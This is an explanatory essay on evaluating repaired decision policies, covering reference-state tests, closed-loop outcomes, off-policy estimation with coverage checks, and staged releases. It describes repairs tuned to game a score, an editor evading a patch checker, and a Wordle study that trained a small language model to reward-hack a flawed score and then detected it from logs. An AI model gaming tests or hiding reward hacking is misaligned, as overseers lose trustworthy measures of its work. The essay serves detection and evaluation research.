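A benchmark's states matter in practice when something other than the repaired policy determines the state it starts from, most clearly when the policy takes over from a person. For example, if a hotel manager sets prices by hand during a conference and then switches the pricing software back on, the software starts with whatever stock of rooms those prices left. A self-driving car that takes over from a human driver in moving traffic also starts from a state its policy didn't produce, and Lan and colleagues give this as a reason for their test.

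A change in demand can have the same effect without a handover. In the four-day hotel, Repair A and Repair B sell four rooms on the first day at 120 dollars, so they never start the second day with 10 rooms. If demand weakens and the same price sells only two rooms, they start the second day with 10, as the benchmark does, and their price for that state starts to affect revenue.

Zhu and Chang found signs of such shifts in their simulator. They built a monitor from records at the middle level of demand and ran it on batches with no planted faults. It raised an alarm in none of 15 batches at the middle level, but in all 15 at low demand and 14 of 15 at high demand. The pooled results would look like a false-alarm rate of 64 percent, but the monitor had correctly detected that conditions had changed. Some of the change may have come from the policy itself, because Zhu and Chang refitted it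 for each level of demand.

If the hotel might return to the old policy, the evaluator needs to run the test in both directions. Suppose guests complain about the repair and the hotel switches back to the benchmark. The benchmark now starts from the stock that the repaired policy left, so the evaluator needs to know how the benchmark performs in the repaired policy's states. The repaired policy starts from the benchmark's states when it first goes live during a booking period, and again if the hotel brings it back later. Khraishi and colleagues recommend a similar check for language models, which involves replaying old conversations through a model and measuring the change before upgrading to it or naming it as a fallback.

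The last case is a duty to keep to approved behaviour, which is one of Zhu and Chang's reasons for measuring distance from a benchmark. Suppose a hotel has promised never to charge more than 180 dollars when most of its rooms are empty. A policy that breaks this promise is at fault even if it earns more, so the cost of each disagreement no longer matters and the missing weights in D1 are less of a problem. The choice of states still matters, because actual breaches will happen in the states the repaired policy reaches. If the approved rule is a program that can supply an action for any state, the evaluator should compare the two policies in those states too.

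### Whether unvisited states are relevant

A fault in a state the policy never visits does not matter if conditions stay the same, but an evaluator rarely knows that the policy will never visit a state. Even if 5,000 test rollouts never reach the state, it could still occur in up to about 0.06 percent of booking periods. A chain with 1,000 hotels, each selling every night of the year, has 365,000 booking periods annually, so the state could occur up to about 220 times a year. That may be too many if a visit could cause serious harm.

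A better objection to some stress tests is that the state could never occur under any policy. Witty and colleagues divide states into those the agent reaches by itself, those it could reach by acting differently, and those that no sequence of actions from the normal start can produce. This objection mostly doesn't apply to reference-state tests, because the benchmark reached every state on the list. It applies more to states that researchers construct and to stored states that leave something out. For example, a hotel record that combined one day's stock with another day's rival prices might describe a situation that cannot arise. Conversations can be artificial in a similar way, because some models can tell when earlier replies under their name are not their own, as Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*.

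Witty and colleagues nevertheless defend tests in unreachable states that differ only slightly from familiar ones. An agent that understood the game should cope with one extra line on the board, so a failure suggests that it has memorised a path. Some experimental evidence links performance in reachable and unreachable states. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents trained on a wider range of experience did better from new starting states, including ones they could not have reached in training. *Explore-Go* (2024) suggests that this is because an agent that has learned the right action in more states is less likely to rely on an accidental feature, such as the background colour.

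Failures in impossible states can therefore reveal something about what a policy has learned, but they are very weak evidence about next month's revenue. An engineer with limited time would do better to start with states that a real takeover or a change in demand could produce.

### Repairs made to pass the test

This assumes that nobody built the repair to pass the test. Suppose that 80 percent of good repairs pass a reference-state test and 20 percent of bad ones do. A pass then multiplies by four the odds that a repair is good. Suppose instead that an editor adjusts every repair to score well on the test, so that 98 percent of good repairs and 90 percent of bad ones pass. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.09. A failure is still informative, because a bad repair is five times as likely to fail as a good one.

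Some of the lost value is due to luck. If 2,500 candidates were equally good and their scores differed only by independent random errors, the highest scorer would still appear about 3.5 standard errors better than average. Testing on new seeds, such as Zhu and Chang's held-out ones, removes this advantage.

New seeds don't help with the other part, which comes from the difference between the score and the goal. An editor given only the score will make whatever changes lower it most easily, whether or not they improve the outcome. These changes score just as well on new rollouts of the same benchmark. The hotel's search programs and the retrained driving planner DiffusionDriveV2 may be examples, because in both cases the score improved while the closed-loop result got worse.

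Lan and colleagues found a related problem when they tried to improve SAC agents by starting most of their practice runs from other trained agents' states. They then tested them on states from agents they had not practised with. On the humanoid, the failure rate after taking over from SAC agents rose from 38.0 to 55.7 percent when the agents had practised on one other agent's states, but fell to 11.4 percent when they had practised on eight agents' states. The researchers suggest that the agents trained with a single partner had overfitted to it. Results varied a lot between agents, and the other robots showed little change or an improvement with one partner, so the rise may be partly chance. But if it is real, training a repaired policy on one benchmark's states could improve its results on that benchmark while making it worse at taking over from other agents.

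During training, their own method sometimes restarts the agent from a state in one of its earlier runs, preferring states where predicted reward is low. With this method, the failure rate in the same humanoid test fell to 5.8 percent. Because the agents had not practised on other agents' states, this result is better evidence that they had learned to recover from unfamiliar positions.

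## How to combine reference-state tests with outcome measures

A reference-state test shows how a repaired policy would act in the benchmark's states, and closed-loop runs show how well it performs. An evaluator who has a simulator and can query the benchmark can do both in this order:

1. Choose the outcome metric and the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results.
2. Run the repaired policy and the benchmark on held-out episodes, and use those episodes only once.
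3. Compare the two policies' behaviour within each episode.
4. Ask the benchmark what it would do in the states that the repaired policy reached.
5. Run the reference-state test.
6. Investigate any disagreement between the scores.

The outcome comes first because it shows whether the repair worked. If the hotel had kept only the repairs that beat the starting policy's score on the reference-state test, it would have discarded the language model's repair, which earned almost as much as the benchmark, and kept tree search's, which earned 9 percent less.

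### Setting a margin and using the episodes once

The first step is to set a margin, the largest loss the hotel will accept, because the test result can depend on it. The language model's hotel policy earned 0.276 dollars less per available room than the benchmark, with a 95 percent interval for the difference from −0.692 to 0.146. If the hotel will accept a loss of 1 percent, or about 1.09 dollars, the whole interval is within the margin and the repair passes. If it will accept only half a percent, the interval extends past the margin and the test is inconclusive. Zhu and Chang describe the two revenues as close but report no margin, so readers have to decide whether the gap is small enough.

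Other audits do fix these numbers beforehand. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) sets a fairness criterion and a tolerance of 5 percent of the average insurance premium, or 18.51 dollars, before examining any company. In their study of policy components, Zhu and Chang decided to accept their fault detector only if the upper 95 percent limit on its false detection rate was at most 20 percent. The detector made no false detections in 20 healthy components, which gave a limit of 13.9 percent. One false detection would have raised the limit to 21.6 percent, too high for the detector to be accepted.

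The second step requires a full set of rollouts. If an engineer revises the repair after seeing the results, testing the next version requires new episodes. Zhu and Chang kept a third pool of seeds for trial runs so they could test their code without using the held-out pool.

A single good result can also be luck. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes an attempt to train a small language model to exploit a flawed score in a word game while its true score fell. One policy seemed to do this, with a true score 0.051 lower than the model it was trained from. Two more training runs with the same recipe, tested with a less noisy method, gave differences of −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the result.

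### Asking the benchmark about the repair's own states

The third step uses episode D1, which the evaluator can calculate from the rollouts of the second step. Episode D1 doesn't show which decisions differed, so the evaluator identifies those in the fourth step.

For each state that the repaired policy reached, the evaluator looks up the benchmark's action and compares it with the policy's. On the 50-step track, this comparison distinguishes Repair A from Repair B, which have the same reference-state score. In the hotel, it would take 150,000 lookups per repair.

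The evaluator can also estimate how much return the disagreements lose. For a random sample of them, the evaluator runs the simulator twice from the same state, starting once with the repaired policy's action and once with the benchmark's. The benchmark makes every later decision in both runs. By the performance difference lemma, the average difference in return between the two runs, multiplied by the number of disagreements per episode, estimates the total gap in return between the policies. The differences at individual states also show where the losses occur.

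Published audits rarely include this step. Most driving studies can't include it, because their benchmark is a recording. The hotel's benchmark can set a price in any state, but Zhu and Chang never compare it with a repaired policy in the states that policy reached. They withheld the benchmark's actions from the editor because their experiment was about repair without state-by-state answers, but an evaluator can use those actions.

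Researchers already routinely use a teacher in training to correct or score a student's actions in the student's own runs. *GuideWalk* (2026) uses DAgger to train a humanoid robot this way. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) describes a similar method for language-model agents, in which a stronger model scores every token the student produces. The same teacher could also do this in an evaluation.

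The benchmark's answers are useful only in states where it can act well. *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026) warns that a student's early mistakes can lead it to states where the teacher's feedback is less reliable. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* tested this by letting the teacher take over from the states where it and the student disagreed most, late in the student's episodes. The teacher could still finish the task, and in every environment it did better than the student from the same states. An evaluator can run the same check on a sample of states. If the benchmark does badly after taking over, its disagreement with the repaired policy is weak evidence of a fault.

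### When the scores disagree

The reference-state test comes fifth. It takes few resources and adds evidence about states that the repaired policy might inherit from the benchmark. Its result and the outcome can combine in four ways.

| Outcome | Reference-state score | Likely explanations | Next measurement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The repair acts much like the benchmark, or grouping hides harmless differences | State-by-state distance; rates of rare harms | Begin a staged release |
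| Good | Bad (the language model's hotel policy) | The differences are harmless or useful, or the repair rarely reaches those states | Benchmark's actions in the repair's states; runs in which the repair takes over from the benchmark | Begin a staged release if takeovers go well or cannot happen, unless the repair breaks an approved rule |
| Bad | Good (tree search) | Grouping hides swapped actions, a few disagreements are very costly, or the fault is in states the benchmark never visits | State-by-state distance in both policies' states | Reject; stop choosing repairs by this score |
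| Bad | Bad (the hotel's placebo) | The repair makes harmful choices in many states | Cost of a sample of disagreements in the repair's states | Reject; keep the current policy while looking for the fault |

A good outcome here means the whole interval is within the margin. If the interval extends past the margin on one side only, the evaluator needs more episodes before using the table. The evaluator should also set a separate threshold for the reference-state score in advance.

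When a policy scores well on the reference states but has a bad outcome, the two state-by-state distances can distinguish between the possible explanations, as they could for tree search. If both distances are small, a few disagreements must be very harmful, perhaps because the policy cannot undo them.

### Repairing the states where a policy failed

Past failures can also supply the states for a test. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues repaired policies made of decision trees. One program searched for unsafe runs, and another found the state in each run where the policy's decision first made it impossible to guarantee safety. A solver then changed the numbers in the trees as little as possible so that the policy chose a different action in each of those states. They repeated these steps until the search found no new faults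 or ran out of time.

Every repaired policy therefore passes a check in the known failing states. To test whether the repairs worked more widely, the researchers ran the policies from up to 10,000 starting states, which in most tasks differed from those they had used to find the faults.

In a car-following task, the share of starting states from which the policy was unsafe fell from 22.4 percent to zero after repair, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 77.6 to 100 percent. But in one version of Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, the unsafe share fell from 1.3 percent to zero while the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 91.8 to 37.3 percent. The repaired policy had started cycling through the same moves.

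The repair in Blocksworld covered only 15 faults, but changing a number in a tree also affects other states that use that number. When the researchers instead overrode the policy's action in just the 15 faulty states, it reached the goal in 92.7 percent of runs but was still unsafe from 0.9 percent of starting states. The repaired policy and the overridden one would both have scored perfectly on a test of the 15 states. The researchers call Blocksworld the only exception to their finding that safety did not reduce how often policies reached the goal, but their results also show a smaller drop, from 17.2 to 13.8 percent, in a delivery task on icy roads.

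### Safeguards on the repair process

An editor might improve a score by changing the test or by using information it shouldn't have, so the evaluator should limit what the editor can change and see. Zhu and Chang's checking program accepted all 2,500 of the language model's patches, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a check would work against an editor that tried to get around it. A strict limit may also rule out the best repair.

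Making, choosing and auditing repairs should also use separate data, as in the hotel experiment. Each of the language model's restarts had its own 100 training seeds, and the selection program used none of them. Without separate seeds for selection, a candidate could be chosen because its training seeds happened to suit it.

A *shuffled-diagnostic placebo*, like the one in the hotel experiment, tests whether the editor uses its feedback. If repairs made with shuffled feedback do just as well, the true feedback probably did not cause the improvement. The placebo should have the same number of attempts as the real run, which roughly doubles the work of producing repairs.

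Finally, the evaluator should set a minimum amount of data for each score and give no score when there is less. The report should state how many cases the evaluator planned to test and how many received a score. In Zhu and Chang's component study, the detector found all 54 of the largest faults that it could score, but those were only 75 percent of the 72 combinations they had planned to test.

### Estimating an outcome from logs

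Sometimes nobody can safely run the repaired policy, and no good simulator exists. A hospital, for example, can't try an untested treatment policy on patients just to measure it. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data from another policy to estimate how well the repaired one would perform.

*Importance weighting* does this by giving more weight to logged actions that the repaired policy would choose more often than the benchmark, and less weight to those it would choose less often. Suppose the log has $n$ rollouts of $T$ steps, and $R_{i,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of rollout $i$. The per-step weighted estimate is

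$$\hat J(r)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_{i,t}R_{i,t},\qquad w_{i,t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\frac{r(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}{b(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})} .$$

Each weight is the product of the ratios for all earlier actions. This version suits the track, where a step's reward depends only on its starting state. When the reward also depends on the current action, the product includes that action's ratio too. Tang and Wiens use this second version in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*.

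The benchmark on the track always chooses steady, so its logs contain no other action. Repairs A and B each choose steady 95 percent of the time, which makes every ratio 0.95. The estimate for both is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}0.95^{t-1}=18.5 .$$

This estimate is correct for Repair A but far too low for Repair B, whose true return is 47.7. The logs contain no slips, so the estimate counts everything after a slip as zero. Repair A earns nothing after slipping because it stays off the track, but Repair B gets back on and keeps earning. Repair C never chooses steady, so its estimate includes only the 1 point from the first step, although its true return is 50.

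The problem is *coverage*, the extent to which the states and actions that matter for one policy appear in data from another. An unbiased estimate usually requires *common support*, meaning that the policy that collected the data has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. Tang and Wiens show that, for a single decision, an estimate without common support leaves out each missing action's average reward, multiplied by how often the new policy would choose that action.

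An evaluator can detect this gap on the track without knowing what happens after a slip. With full coverage, the weights at each step average 1 over many rollouts. For Repairs A and B, the average falls to 0.08 by the last step because 92 percent of their rollouts would have left the logged path by then. Each step earns between 0 and 1 point, so the evaluator can conclude from the logs only that each repair's return is between 18.5 and 50.

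### Thin coverage in real logs

Even when every action appears in the logs, multiplying many ratios can leave a few rollouts with nearly all the weight. The *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, measures how evenly the weight is spread. It equals the number of rollouts when all weights are the same and 1 when a single rollout has all the weight.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a policy that chooses fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis every four hours. The test used records of 500 patients, but the effective sample size was 1.9. Even for a simpler policy that only imitated clinicians, it was 2.46, because small differences from the clinicians' choices multiplied over many decisions.

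The researchers therefore combined the weights with a learned model that predicts outcomes. They estimated that the new policy was better than the clinicians' by 0.214 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95 percent interval from 0.091 to 0.300 that doesn't include the uncertainty from training the models. For the imitating policy, the combined method gave −0.481, while the learned model alone gave 0.583. For another policy, the combined estimate was 1.136, which is higher than any possible outcome. These results are a reason for caution about the estimated benefit, and the researchers say the policy would need prospective testing before any clinical use.

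A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee good coverage either. On the track, every logged rollout has the same weight, so the effective sample size for Repair B equals the number of rollouts, even though the estimate is wrong by 29 points. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found a similar problem when estimating the quality of language models' replies from logs. Adjusting the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1 percent to above 80 percent, but the estimates still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47 percent of the time.

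They measured coverage by defining a region that contains 90 percent of the new model's replies and calculating the share of logged replies that fall within it. For models that differed meaningfully from the logged one, coverage was 19 to 49 percent. They recommend relying on logs only when coverage is at least 70 percent. In their tests, only near-copies of the logged model reached that level.

Having each model write new replies worked much better. An automated judge, calibrated against more expensive ratings, then put 94 percent of pairs in the right order. Those ratings came from GPT-5, so this doesn't show that people would agree with the rankings. The method also works only when new replies are cheap and harmless to produce, as in ordinary chat but not in medical treatment.

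A more basic problem is that many logs don't record how likely each action was. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company whose decisions come partly from machine learning and partly from hand-written rules. The evaluator then has to estimate the probabilities, which adds another source of error. *OTROPE* (2026) checks coverage without these probabilities by comparing each new reply's distance to the nearest logged reply with its distance to the nearest other new reply.

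Evaluators can sometimes fill gaps in the logs by asking experts what would probably have happened after an action that wasn't logged, as Tang and Wiens propose. On the track, one correct answer about what follows a slip would distinguish Repair A from Repair B. But adding the answers as extra records distorts the data, because states with an answer then count twice. In Tang and Wiens's example, this gives an estimate of 2/3 for a policy whose true value is 1/2. They avoid the problem by dividing each original record's weight between the logged action and the experts' answers.

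A few live runs can help more than a large log. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which 5,000 episodes from a random policy cover a new policy's states so poorly that the evaluator returns no estimate. Adding 200 episodes from a slightly randomised version of the new policy triples the effective sample size, and the new policy then passes the coverage checks.

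### Coverage as a warning sign

If poor coverage means that a policy has changed a lot, it might also be a sign that the policy has changed for the worse. The Wordle study tested this with 2,000 logged games, in which the logging policy chose a random word 15 percent of the time. The study set a minimum effective sample size in advance, at 5 percent of the games. A "hacked" policy in this study has learned to raise a flawed training score while its true score falls.

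| Policy | Effective sample size (% of games) | Estimated training score | Actual training score | Words the logging policy would rarely choose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly retrained | 64 | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 | 5 |
| Worse on both scores | 12 | 0.365 | 0.355 | 12 |
| Better on both scores | 3 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 1 |
| Hacked, mild version | 0 | 0.321 | 0.443 | 16 |
| Hacked, solves more games | 0 | 0.507 | 0.524 | 15 |
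| Hacked, severe version | 0 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 15 |

The minimum shows whether to trust an estimate, not whether the policy is good. All three hacked policies fell below it, but so did the policy that had really improved. The policy that was worse on both scores rightly stayed above it, because its estimate was accurate enough to show that it had become worse.

The last column separates the policies better. The improved policy played very differently from the logging policy but mostly chose words that were also plausible under the logging policy. The policy whose hacking result the author withdrew chose unlikely words 12 percent of the time, although its true score had barely changed. The evidence is very limited because it comes from one small model, one game, one flawed score and one random seed. The hacked policies learned from a scripted teacher, after seven attempts to produce hacking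 through ordinary reinforcement learning had failed.

The author suggests using coverage to decide which policies to test directly first, for example in an isolated environment or a small live trial.

### Releasing the repair in stages

Zhu and Chang would require a held-out audit before either of two kinds of cautious release. One is a *shadow* release, in which the current policy stays in charge and the system only records what the repair would have done. This can reveal missing data or software errors at almost no risk. But if the current policy is the benchmark, a shadow release is another reference-state test, run on current states, so it can't show where the repair's own actions would lead.

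In a *canary* release, the repair makes real decisions in a small share of cases. A hotel chain should assign whole booking periods to the repair at random, because a price on one day affects the rooms left on later days. It should also avoid comparing competing hotels. If a hotel using the repair undercuts a nearby hotel that still uses the benchmark, it raises its own revenue and lowers the revenue it is compared with.

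A canary release can detect large losses quickly but not small ones. If revenue varied as much as it does in Zhu and Chang's simulator, the chain would need about 170 booking periods under each policy for an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss as large as tree search's. To have the same chance of detecting a 1 percent loss, it would need about 14,000 under each. So a small trial that shows no obvious problem is weak evidence that the repair is within a 1 percent margin.

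The chain should decide in advance what loss or harm would end the trial, and check that the benchmark can take over with whatever stock the repair leaves. If the results stay within the limits, the chain can use the repair in a larger share of booking periods and check again. The trial also records the states the repair reaches, so the chain can compute the benchmark's price in each of them, even without a simulator.
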